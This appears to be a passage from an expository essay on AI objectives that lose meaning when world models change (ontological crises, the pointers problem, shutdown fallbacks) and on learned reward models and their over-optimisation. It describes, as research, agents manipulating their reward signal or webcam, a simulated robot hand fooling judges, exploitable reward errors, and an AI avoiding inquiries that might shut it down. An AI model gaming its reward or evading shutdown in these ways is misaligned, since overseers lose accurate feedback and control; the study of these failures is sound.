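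A deadline restores a best policy for the button, which is to press at the last permitted step, but only if the deadline stays fixed. Hutter considers an agent that always looks two steps ahead. At every step, its best plan is to wait and press at the next step, so it never presses.

Discounting also works, but the discount factor then determines when the agent presses. If pressing at step t is worth γᵗ(1 − 1/t), the best step is 4 for γ = 0.9 and 32 for γ = 0.999. A designer who cares only about the undiscounted reward can instead ask for a policy that comes within a chosen margin of the unreachable maximum. With a margin of 0.01, the agent must press at step 100 or later.

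## Goals whose terms stop referring when the world model changes

An objective can also become undefined because the agent learns something. An agent's **ontology** is the set of states and objects its world model uses to describe the world. If a designer defines a utility function on those states and the agent then adopts a better model with different states, the utility function is undefined on all the new states.

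*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a hypothetical AI programmed to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, but as its scientific understanding improves, it concludes that souls don't exist. Its new world model contains no souls, so the objective no longer ranks its options.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this situation an **ontological crisis**. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmer has defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all. The parcel robot lacks a score only on idle days, but this agent may lose all its scores at once.

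### A map from the new model to the old

De Blanc's repair is to translate the new states into old ones and then apply the old utility function. If U is the old utility function and φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, the new utility function is

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t),

where the sum runs over all the old states.

To choose φ, de Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and that state produces an observation. The old and new models share the same actions and observations. De Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for a pair of maps that let each model simulate the other:

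1. Start in a new state and translate it into old states with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back into new states with ψ.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The same test applies in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the model's own prediction and q is the translated one. The divergence is 0 if the two agree, and infinite if q assigns probability 0 to an outcome that has positive probability under p. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

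He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other places have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer search produced this map, the best of ten runs:

| New place | Corresponding old place | New utility |
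|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The middle place is split because no place in the old corridor resembles it. New place 2 is one step from the left end, like old place 2, and new place 4 is one step from the right end, like old place 3, but the middle place is two steps from both ends. If φ sent it only to old place 3, the old model would predict that one step right reaches the end and give probability 0 to what really happens, so the divergence would be infinite. Sending it only to old place 2 would cause the same error for a step left.

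The map therefore has to hedge. Let p be the probability that the middle place corresponds to old place 3. In de Blanc's solution, ψ sends old places 2 and 3 back to the right new places with a probability of about 0.715. The translated prediction then gives a probability of 0.715p to the true result of a step left, and 0.715(1 − p) to the true result of a step right. The two divergences add up to

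−log(0.715p) − log(0.715(1 − p)),

which is smallest when p is 1/2.

The split makes no difference to this agent, because old places 2 and 3 both have a utility of 0. If its goal had been to stand in old place 2, new place 2 would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5, even though nobody decided to give the middle place half credit.

### What the translation leaves undecided

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models and agents whose sensors or motors change.

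In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter wrote that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms seemed "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric and whose use the paper doesn't justify.

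The choice of how to measure mismatch affects the result. Suppose we measure each mismatch by the probability that the translated prediction is wrong. For the two steps from the middle place, these probabilities are 1 − 0.715p and 1 − 0.715(1 − p). They add up to 1.285 for every p, so if the rest of the translation stays the same, an even split is no better than any other by this measure. The middle place could then be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the agent that wants to stand in old place 2.

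Simulating the world well also doesn't guarantee a sensible utility function. An agent might know ten positions along a line, with utilities from 0 to 9, and then discover that there are a hundred. If the map sends each block of ten new positions to one old position, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4. The agent then has no reason to move from 40 to 49, although its goal was to get as far along the line as possible. A probabilistic map can smooth out these steps, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't require smoothing.

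His method also does not indicate when it has failed. The probabilities in φ add up to 1 for every new state, so every new state gets a utility, even if the two models have almost nothing in common. An AI that used it after giving up its belief in souls would treat each soulless state as a mixture of states with souls. A large remaining divergence could serve as a warning, but the designer would have to choose the threshold.

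### Objectives that use only observations or physics

An agent receives the same kind of observations even when its theories change, so a designer could define utility on observations alone. AIXI's utility, for example, depends only on the rewards it receives. De Blanc rejects this option because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

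Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Ontology identification* illustrates the problem using an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. If the agent's utility depends on what its webcam shows, it can succeed by taking control of the webcam and displaying pictures of diamonds. This utility function is defined for every sequence of webcam observations, but it is the wrong objective. It also becomes undefined if someone replaces the webcam with a different sensor.

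Tegmark thinks that only goals expressed in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. He sees no reason to expect any of these goals to be good for people. Maximising entropy, for instance, would make the universe uniform and lifeless. The guarantee also seems too strong, since de Blanc's temperature goal used a physical quantity, and Yudkowsky points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

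### Caring only about unlikely worlds

Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems easy to define. A diamond is made of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. He imagines a programmer who knows about atoms but not what they are made of. The programmer writes a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of indivisible atoms, with a utility function that counts carbon atoms bonded this way.

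An agent built to make diamonds, whose hypotheses all treat atoms as indivisible, can never conclude that atoms have parts. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest hypothesis left is that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

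An agent that could believe in nuclear physics would behave in the same way if its utility function had the same constant value, k, in every universe without indivisible carbon. Let ε be the probability it still gives to universes with such carbon. The expected utility of an action a is

(1 − ε) · k + ε · E[diamonds | a, indivisible carbon].

The first term is the same for every action, so the second determines the choice however small ε is. The default value of an idle day acts as a threshold because the robot can choose to be idle. This agent can't choose which physics is true, so the default makes it ignore the universes it thinks are real.

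Tegmark's AI would have the same problem if its objective assigned 0 to every world without souls. Even if the AI were almost certain that souls don't exist, it might devote all its resources to the remaining chance that they do.

### Finding what the old terms corresponded to

Common sense suggests that the diamond maximiser should instead respond to nuclear physics by counting nuclei with six protons, because that is the kind of nucleus carbon atoms turned out to have. Yudkowsky calls the problem of reconnecting a goal to a changed world model utility rebinding, and writes that nobody has proposed a formula for it.

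Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues for trying to carry a goal over to the new world model. People who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that heat was an illusion and nothing is left to value, or that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and go on enjoying warm summers. Arbital recommends the second reaction as a default. If X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes over X's role in the utility function.

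This rule is a value judgement. Neither someone who has stopped caring about warmth nor someone who values moving particles wants to change, so consistency doesn't favor either position. Arbital instead appeals to people who are still undecided, arguing that it would be strange to demand that physics match the concepts people happened to start with.

The rule gives a clear answer only if a single new thing fills the old role. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The old utility function didn't distinguish kinds of carbon, so it doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can't settle just by learning more about chimpanzees' brains. Splitting an old category can force a moral decision about cases nobody had to consider before.

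Sometimes the old term came from a mistaken theory. In the 18th century, many scientists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose one of them had built a robot to keep butter cool, with the objective of minimising the caloric in the butter. Arbital's options for people who have valued caloric would apply to the robot as follows:

- **Give up.** Butter contains no caloric, so every plan gets a perfect score and the robot lets the butter melt.
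- **Find the nearest substitute.** Electricity also flows between objects, so the robot might remove electric charge from the butter.
- **Go back to the reason for the theory.** The designer wanted cool butter, so the robot lowers its temperature.

People can take the last option because they still have the feelings that attracted them to the theory, but the robot has only the formula unless the designer also recorded the formula's purpose.

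Going back too far also has a drawback. Arbital notes that the belief that God created all souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. A procedure that discarded every moral conviction with a false belief in its history might discard some of the best ones. Keeping them all would preserve many that are incoherent or cruel, and Arbital leaves open how to decide which to keep.

Some terms have no counterpart in the new world model. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) discusses a machine that medieval designers might have built to fight disease by eradicating witches. When a model replaces atoms with smaller particles, there is usually some link between the old category and the new one, but there is no such link between witches and bacteria. Pärnpuu's machine measures its success by the level of disease, so it could at least discover that killing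 supposed witches doesn't help.

A machine whose only objective was to minimise the number of witches would have no such check. If it became certain that there were none, it would have nothing left to do. But if it assigned each person a one-in-a-million probability of being a witch, it could lower the expected number of witches by killing anyone.

Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise much earlier than the dramatic scientific discoveries in these examples. An agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and a program that looked for them in the old representation would then stop working.

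### Values that refer to people's own models

The same gap appears when an AI takes its goals from people, even if its own model never changes. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people mostly value **latent variables**, things a model infers from observations but never observes directly. For example, we infer trees, cars and happy friends from the light that reaches our eyes. An AI with a better model may not divide the world up the same way.

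The AI should not aim at people's estimates of these variables, because people want others to be happy whether or not they ever hear about it. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People give low ranks to worlds whose pictures show mass graves, so the AI may learn to prefer worlds in which massacres go unreported.

The things a person values may exist only in that person's model of the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but the happiness of ghosts isn't defined in the AI's own model. Many other concepts do correspond to something outside the model. Trees, for example, form a pattern that helps to predict what one will find in many places, so even an alien with a very different model could probably recognise it. The pointers problem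 is to determine which latent variables in a person's model correspond to something outside it, and to what.

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski points out that valuing the happiness of ghosts that don't exist is often harmless, because there is nothing to do for them. If the person already has a settled view of what to do in a world without ghosts, the AI can learn that view. The problem is harder when someone's whole morality rests on pleasing ancestral ghosts and they wouldn't trust their own first reaction to learning that ghosts don't exist. They might keep all their values and drop the explanation, or drop every value they had explained by ghosts, including honesty. They might also try to work out which values they would have had anyway. Demski thinks such a person needs philosophical help, which a formula for matching two models doesn't provide.

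Demski also objects to always using the best available translation, because even the best one may be bad. In that case he would like the AI to "gracefully fail". He suggests that the AI should use models that track what people care about well by people's own standards. For example, people might think of depression as a single hidden condition, while the AI's model contains only a network of symptoms that reinforce one another. People could still come to believe that the AI's estimates of depression are more accurate than their own, just as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist.

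This approach would let an AI use a better model of depression without first proving that the two concepts match. It also gives the AI a reason to look trustworthy, so people would need to check how the AI works as well as what it reports. It doesn't help with ghosts once people stop believing in them, because the AI's estimate then has no true value to track.

### Values for events instead of complete worlds

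All these difficulties start with a utility function on the complete states of some model. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues that a rational agent doesn't need one. He favors a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns a probability P and a value V directly to events, such as "the parcel arrives intact". The main requirement is that values average correctly. If A and B can't both happen,

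V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In the usual theory, V(A) is an average of the utilities of all the complete worlds in which A happens. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent can always divide an event into smaller ones, and these divisions need not end in complete worlds.

This suits an agent whose model becomes more detailed. Suppose the parcel robot values an intact delivery at 1, and then learns that 20% of intact parcels have invisible cracks. If x is the value of delivering a cracked parcel and y the value of delivering a sound one, the rule requires

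0.2x + 0.8y = 1.

The robot could value the cracked parcel and the sound one at 1 each, at 0.6 and 1.1, or at 0 and 1.25. The old value still limits the new ones, and the robot can keep using it for plans that don't affect cracks, but the rule doesn't determine how bad a crack is.

A discovery that rules out an event is harder to handle. Once an agent gives the existence of souls a probability of 0, every event in which souls exist has a weight of 0 in the formula. If the agent had already assigned a value to "people are compassionate and there are no souls", it can act on that value. If it valued compassion only as a way to save souls and never considered a world without them, it needs a new value, which the averaging rule doesn't supply.

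Demski sees another advantage for goals like "someone presses the button one day". No program can always tell from a finite part of a history whether anyone will ever press the button, so the goal has no computable utility function on complete histories. An agent can still value the event at 1 and its opposite at 0, but it then needs the event's probability, which in some environments no program can compute.

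### Goals defined by a description

A designer who doubts that today's concepts will last could describe the goal indirectly and let the AI work out what fits the description. Nick Bostrom calls this **indirect normativity** in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers it mainly because every past age held moral beliefs that now look terrible, so ours probably contain serious errors too, and an AI with a fixed list of values could make those errors permanent.

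His leading example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. This description may not pick out a single answer, because different people's idealised wishes might conflict or the idealisation might not produce a definite result.

The proposal includes a safeguard against this. On Bostrom's reading, the AI should act on a feature of the extrapolated wishes only if it can predict that feature fairly confidently and different people's wishes broadly agree on it. For example, it might not be able to predict what art people would want, but it could be confident that they wouldn't want everyone to be in constant agony. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to steer the world toward one.

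This guard treats an unknown wish the same as a nonexistent one, although the AI can learn more about only the unknown one. If idealised people would never agree, the AI has to leave the matter to actual people.

Bostrom also discusses an AI whose goal is to do what is morally right. This goal presupposes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a reading guide to his book, notes that without such facts the goal would not lead the AI to do anything. She adds that designers could ask the AI to evaluate whether moral realism is true and to do something else if it isn't.

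The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, is inclined to think that objective morality either doesn't exist or doesn't make sense. He suggests that designers could therefore instruct the AI, if it discovers this, to shut itself down or take some other default action they have judged harmless.

### When the fallback applies

Häggström's two possibilities call for different wording. If moral facts don't exist, then "objective morality exists" is false, and a clause that begins "if objective morality does not exist" applies. If the notion of objective morality makes no sense, that sentence may be neither true nor false, and the clause may never apply. A safer clause would have the AI shut down unless it has established that moral facts exist. But philosophers have argued about this for centuries, so such an AI might shut down soon after it starts running.

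The designer also has to choose how sure the AI must be. Bostrom notes that humanity's extrapolated volition, its idealised wish, might be for the AI to do nothing. He says the AI should shut down safely if it establishes this with "sufficient probability", but he doesn't give a number.

One way to find a number is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let s be the cost of shutting down when the description does pick something out, and h the cost of carrying on when it doesn't. The AI should shut down when the probability of failure is above

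s/(s + h).

If carrying on by mistake is nine times as bad as shutting down by mistake, the threshold for shutting down is 10%. A shutdown that people can easily reverse does little harm, which supports a low threshold.

The result is different if the designer puts the fallback into the utility function. Suppose that shutting down scores f if there are no moral facts and 0 if there are, while acting on the best available moral theory scores m if there are moral facts and 0 if there aren't. The AI then shuts down only if the probability of moral facts is below f/(f + m). With f = 1 and m = 1, the threshold is 50%. With f = 1 and m = 999, it is 0.1%, so the AI would keep acting on its moral theory even if it were 99.8% sure that there were no moral facts. A moral theory that attaches enormous value to the future of the universe could make m much larger. The designer would have to choose f without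 knowing m, because the AI was supposed to discover what is morally valuable.

Somebody also has to judge whether the description has failed, and in Häggström's proposal the AI does this. An AI that cares only about doing what is right loses nothing by its own standard if it shuts down in a world without moral facts. But an imperfect investigation could lead it to shut down in a world with moral facts, where it could have done good. It therefore has a reason to avoid questions that might cause a mistaken shutdown.

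Yudkowsky considers having an AI ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. He warns that the same problem could then affect the AI's definition of "programmers". If its instructions define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not be able to find anyone to ask. Programmers could keep a way to stop the AI that doesn't depend on its finding them, but they would have to notice that something is wrong.

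The fallback action can also fail. "Do something harmless" would be a poor instruction for an AI that has just concluded that no moral terms make sense. Häggström's version avoids this because people choose the action in advance by their own standards, but they may still choose one that is harmless only in some situations. For example, a parcel robot can safely stop in the depot, but not halfway across a railway line.

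## Why a learned objective has a value everywhere

When designers can't write a formula for what people want, they can collect people's judgements of examples and train a network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model returns a number for any input in the right format, including inputs about which the judges had no view. The number doesn't indicate whether the judges had a view.

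### Training on comparisons

Judges usually compare two examples instead of scoring each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. For language models, judges compare two answers to the same prompt.

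The **Bradley–Terry model**, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two examples, it predicts that a judge prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(the judge's choice). For a 95% prediction, this term is 0.05 if the judge makes the predicted choice and about 3 if the judge makes the other one.

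The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small added layer that converts the language model's final internal state into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an example built on a model with 72 billion parameters.

As with pairs of equally long clips, adding a constant to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the comparisons. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because each pair of answers shares a prompt. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt may therefore be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another. This doesn't matter when the score is used only to choose between answers to the same prompt, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

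### A score for every token

A reward model computes its score by a fixed series of arithmetic operations that work on any text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this to test ten publicly available reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others.

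The vocabularies include fragments of computer code, emoji and several kinds of blank space. Probably no judge had compared two kinds of blank space as candidates for the greatest thing ever, but each kind received a score. The ten models also ranked the tokens quite differently, although their developers had trained them for similar purposes.

A reward model extends the judges' comparisons to a value for every input, and many other extensions would also fit those comparisons. In Lean, someone chose the value of 1/0 and wrote it into the library, where users can look it up. A reward model's value for an unfamiliar input instead results from the training method, without anyone choosing it.

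### Two features that always agree

Suppose a reward model scores a robot's visit to a customer by two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the customer signed for a parcel, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the customer received one. The score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and training has to find the weights w₁ and w₂. In every training example, either both things happened or neither did. The judges prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0) in 73% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model requires a gap of 1. The data therefore fix the sum w₁ + w₂ = 1 and nothing else.

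| w₁ | w₂ | Score of (0, 0) | Score of (1, 1) | Score of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

All four rows fit the data equally well, and a million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. But they differ in their score for (1, 0), a signature without a parcel, which can have any score without changing the fit.

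One common method, minimum-norm fitting, picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares. With w₂ = 1 − w₁, that sum is w₁² + (1 − w₁)², which is smallest at w₁ = 0.5, so a signature without a parcel scores 0.5. Designers rarely choose such a method for the score it gives that input. Christiano and colleagues, for example, penalized squared weights as a general guard against fitting the training data too closely.

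Ordinary training can have the same effect without a penalty. Because the two features are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.8 and 0, the difference of 0.8 persists and they end at 0.9 and 0.1.

If a signature without a parcel is worth nothing, a score of 0.5 is an error that the robot can exploit. If it can collect three signatures in the time it takes to deliver one parcel, it earns 1.5 by collecting signatures and 1 by delivering.

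### What the starting model contributes

Developers build large reward models from language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting model matters. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2 with the same comparisons and settings, and again used them to score single words as answers to questions about what is best.

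The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models' word probabilities differed in the same way. The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed with more data, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a smaller experiment with a third family of models, Qwen, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons.

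The results show that two teams could buy the same judgements, follow the same procedure and still get objectives that reward different things. But single-word answers are an unusual test, and the models might disagree more or less about long ones.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Like a don't-care case, an ambiguity that the data leave in the reward function does no harm if it can't change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues worked out which ambiguities remain with several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and judges who choose exactly as the theory predicts.

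One harmless ambiguity is **potential shaping**. Give each state s a number Φ(s), with 0 for final states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 0 at the depot, 5 on the road and 0 at the customer's door, where the episode ends. With γ = 1, the robot gains 5 by setting out and loses 5 by arriving, so the total is unchanged. Comparisons of complete episodes can't reveal the added terms, but these terms don't affect the best policy, even in a different environment. They matter if the designer later changes γ. With γ = 0.5 and the same rewards, they add 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the trip's discounted total.

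Perfectly consistent judges can reveal less than judges who make random errors. Suppose a broken parcel is worth 0, a late one 1, and a punctual one r, where r is above 1. Consistent judges always prefer the punctual parcel to the late one, whether r is 1.1 or 100. But the robot needs to know more about r to choose between a plan that certainly delivers late and one that is equally likely to deliver on time or break the parcel. The second plan is better only if r is above 2. If the judges err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and prefer the punctual parcel to the late one 88% of the time, the gap between the two values is about 2, so r is about 3.

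In the table, "harmless" means that the best policy stays the same:

| What remains open | Data that leave it open | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive factor multiplying every reward | Error-free comparisons | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Comparisons of complete episodes | Harmless | Harmless if γ stays the same |
| Rewards for impossible steps | Comparisons of any kind | Harmless | Can do harm if the steps become possible |
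| How an action's reward divides among its possible results | Demonstrations by an expert who makes random errors | Harmless | Can do harm if the probabilities change |
| Size of the gaps between outcomes | Error-free comparisons, in some environments | Can do harm | Can do harm |

The lift that sometimes stops at the roof is an example of the fourth row. Skalse and colleagues add that if very different states are reachable in the new environment, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies, as the score of (1, 0) did.

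The assumption of unlimited data is generous. With unlimited comparisons of everything that can happen, judges would eventually see a signature without a parcel. A real dataset covers a tiny part of what can happen, so even an input that was reachable from the first day can have a score that no judgement supports.

### How optimisation finds the errors

An error on a rare input has little effect until something makes the input common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt:

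| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward ranks the two common answers correctly, but it gives the highest score to the rare answer, which is the worst. A simple way to optimise is **best-of-N**, which means generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. The averages for this example are:

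| N | Learned reward | True quality | Chance of keeping answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

At first, optimisation helps by replacing answer 2 with answer 1. As N grows, answer 3 is more likely to appear at least once, and it is chosen whenever it appears. The learned reward keeps rising even after true quality starts to fall, so someone watching only the reward would see steady improvement. Researchers call this decline in true quality **over-optimisation**.

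The true reward can start to fall before optimization finds a rare output. In a small exact model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward started at 0.31. When the learned reward overrated some rare, poor outputs, selecting the highest-scoring of many outputs raised the true reward to 0.68 before it fell towards 0.10. When the largest error was on an already common output, the true reward fell from the start.

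Reward errors among the highest-scoring outputs harm training the most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward that reverses the ranking of the best answers with one that reverses the ranking of the worst. The first looks acceptable under light optimisation, but the trained model's win rate collapses as optimisation increases. A reward that ranks only the good answers correctly is enough to guide training, because the model soon stops producing bad ones.

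Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods deteriorate in a similar way when they move the model far from its original behavior.

### How much more data helps

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true reward to compare with the learned one. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. The gold score first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behavior and the original, and then fell.

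Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of training data affects the peak. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-N for many values of N. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score for any N.

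The peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, roughly as √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. A log M curve fitted almost as well as √(log M), at 99.0%, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held with added random errors that changed about a third of the judgements.

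Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple theory in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. If optimisation may move behavior by a divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 1 and K large enough not to matter, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

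Human judges sometimes have no preference, but an experiment of this design can't show what happens in those cases, because the gold model is itself a network that returns a number for every input.

### Judges who have no preference

Christiano and colleagues let their judges say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data. The trained network still scores both clips in an incomparable pair, so it predicts a preference that the judge declined to give.

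Other set-ups require the judge to choose one option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this requirement among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model, along with the assumption that preferences are transitive. A judge who has to choose between incomparable options may pick at random, which looks like indifference in the data.

The choice between a legal and a musical career shows what goes wrong. Suppose judges split evenly between the musical career and the legal one, and also between the musical career and a slightly improved legal one, but 90% prefer the improved legal career to the original. The even splits require all three scores to be equal, while the 90% requires a gap of 2.2. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best compromise is:

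| Career | Score |
|---|---|
| Improved legal | 0.58 |
| Musical | 0 |
| Original legal | −0.58 |

According to these scores, 64% of judges should prefer the improved legal career to the musical one, and 64% should prefer the musical career to the original legal one. The judges expressed neither preference, but an optimiser that uses the scores will choose the improved legal career every time.

A judge may also form a preference only because someone asks for one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, the judge may have had no preference for the reward model to learn before the question, and a different wording might have produced a different answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values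 off against each other. For other tasks, they suggest representations that can leave options unranked, such as utilities given as several numbers or as a range.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from **partial preferences**, which cover only some situations. Someone who prefers a tidy depot to an untidy one is usually imagining two depots that are otherwise the same, so the preference doesn't cover a depot that is tidy because the robot threw the parcels away. Armstrong proposes combining many partial preferences into one utility function, which requires rules for situations where none of them applies or where they conflict. These rules are choices about how to extend the preferences, but at least a designer can state them and other people can object. Training a reward model involves the same choices but leaves them implicit.

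### Judges who misunderstand what they see

Judges may have clear values and still give misleading answers because they are wrong about what happened. In an early experiment, judges watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, and the judges approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting the approval as applying to the successful grasp the judges believed they saw.

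They describe a person's concepts as a list of features, each with a value R_f to that person. An episode contains each feature f to some degree λ_f, so its true worth is Σ λ_f R_f. The judge sees only an observation of the episode, such as a video, and believes that each feature is present to a degree ε_f. The judge's feedback is therefore

Σ ε_f R_f.

The features belong to the judge and need not match how the AI represents the world. Lang and Forré call this account of how observations lead to beliefs and feedback a **human belief model**.

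Suppose a judge watching through a doorbell camera sees a customer sign and assumes that a parcel arrived. The visit was really (1, 0), a signature without a parcel, but the judge believes it was (1, 1) and gives it a score of 1. Ordinary training would fit w₁ = 1, which values a signature alone at 1. With a correct belief model, the score implies only that w₁ + w₂ = 1.

This removes the error but leaves the original ambiguity. To settle w₁, the judge also has to evaluate something they believe to be a signature without a parcel. A staged video would work if the judge believed it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features possible in the environment is a weighted sum of the judge's beliefs. For two features, the beliefs (1, 1) and (1, 0) are enough, but (1, 1) alone is not.

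Nobody has a complete list of another person's concepts. Lang and Forré show that a designer can replace the true belief model with a broader one, provided the broader model is still complete in the sense just described and can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, if each human concept matches some weighted sum of those features. The work is theoretical and assumes that the person already has a fixed value for every feature, so it can correct for a person's mistaken judgments but not for the lack of a view.

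### When learning beyond the examples works

One could object that this criticism applies to all learning, since the purpose of learning is to go beyond the examples. A reward model that assigned values only to the answers people had judged would be useless for training, because almost every answer a language model writes is new.

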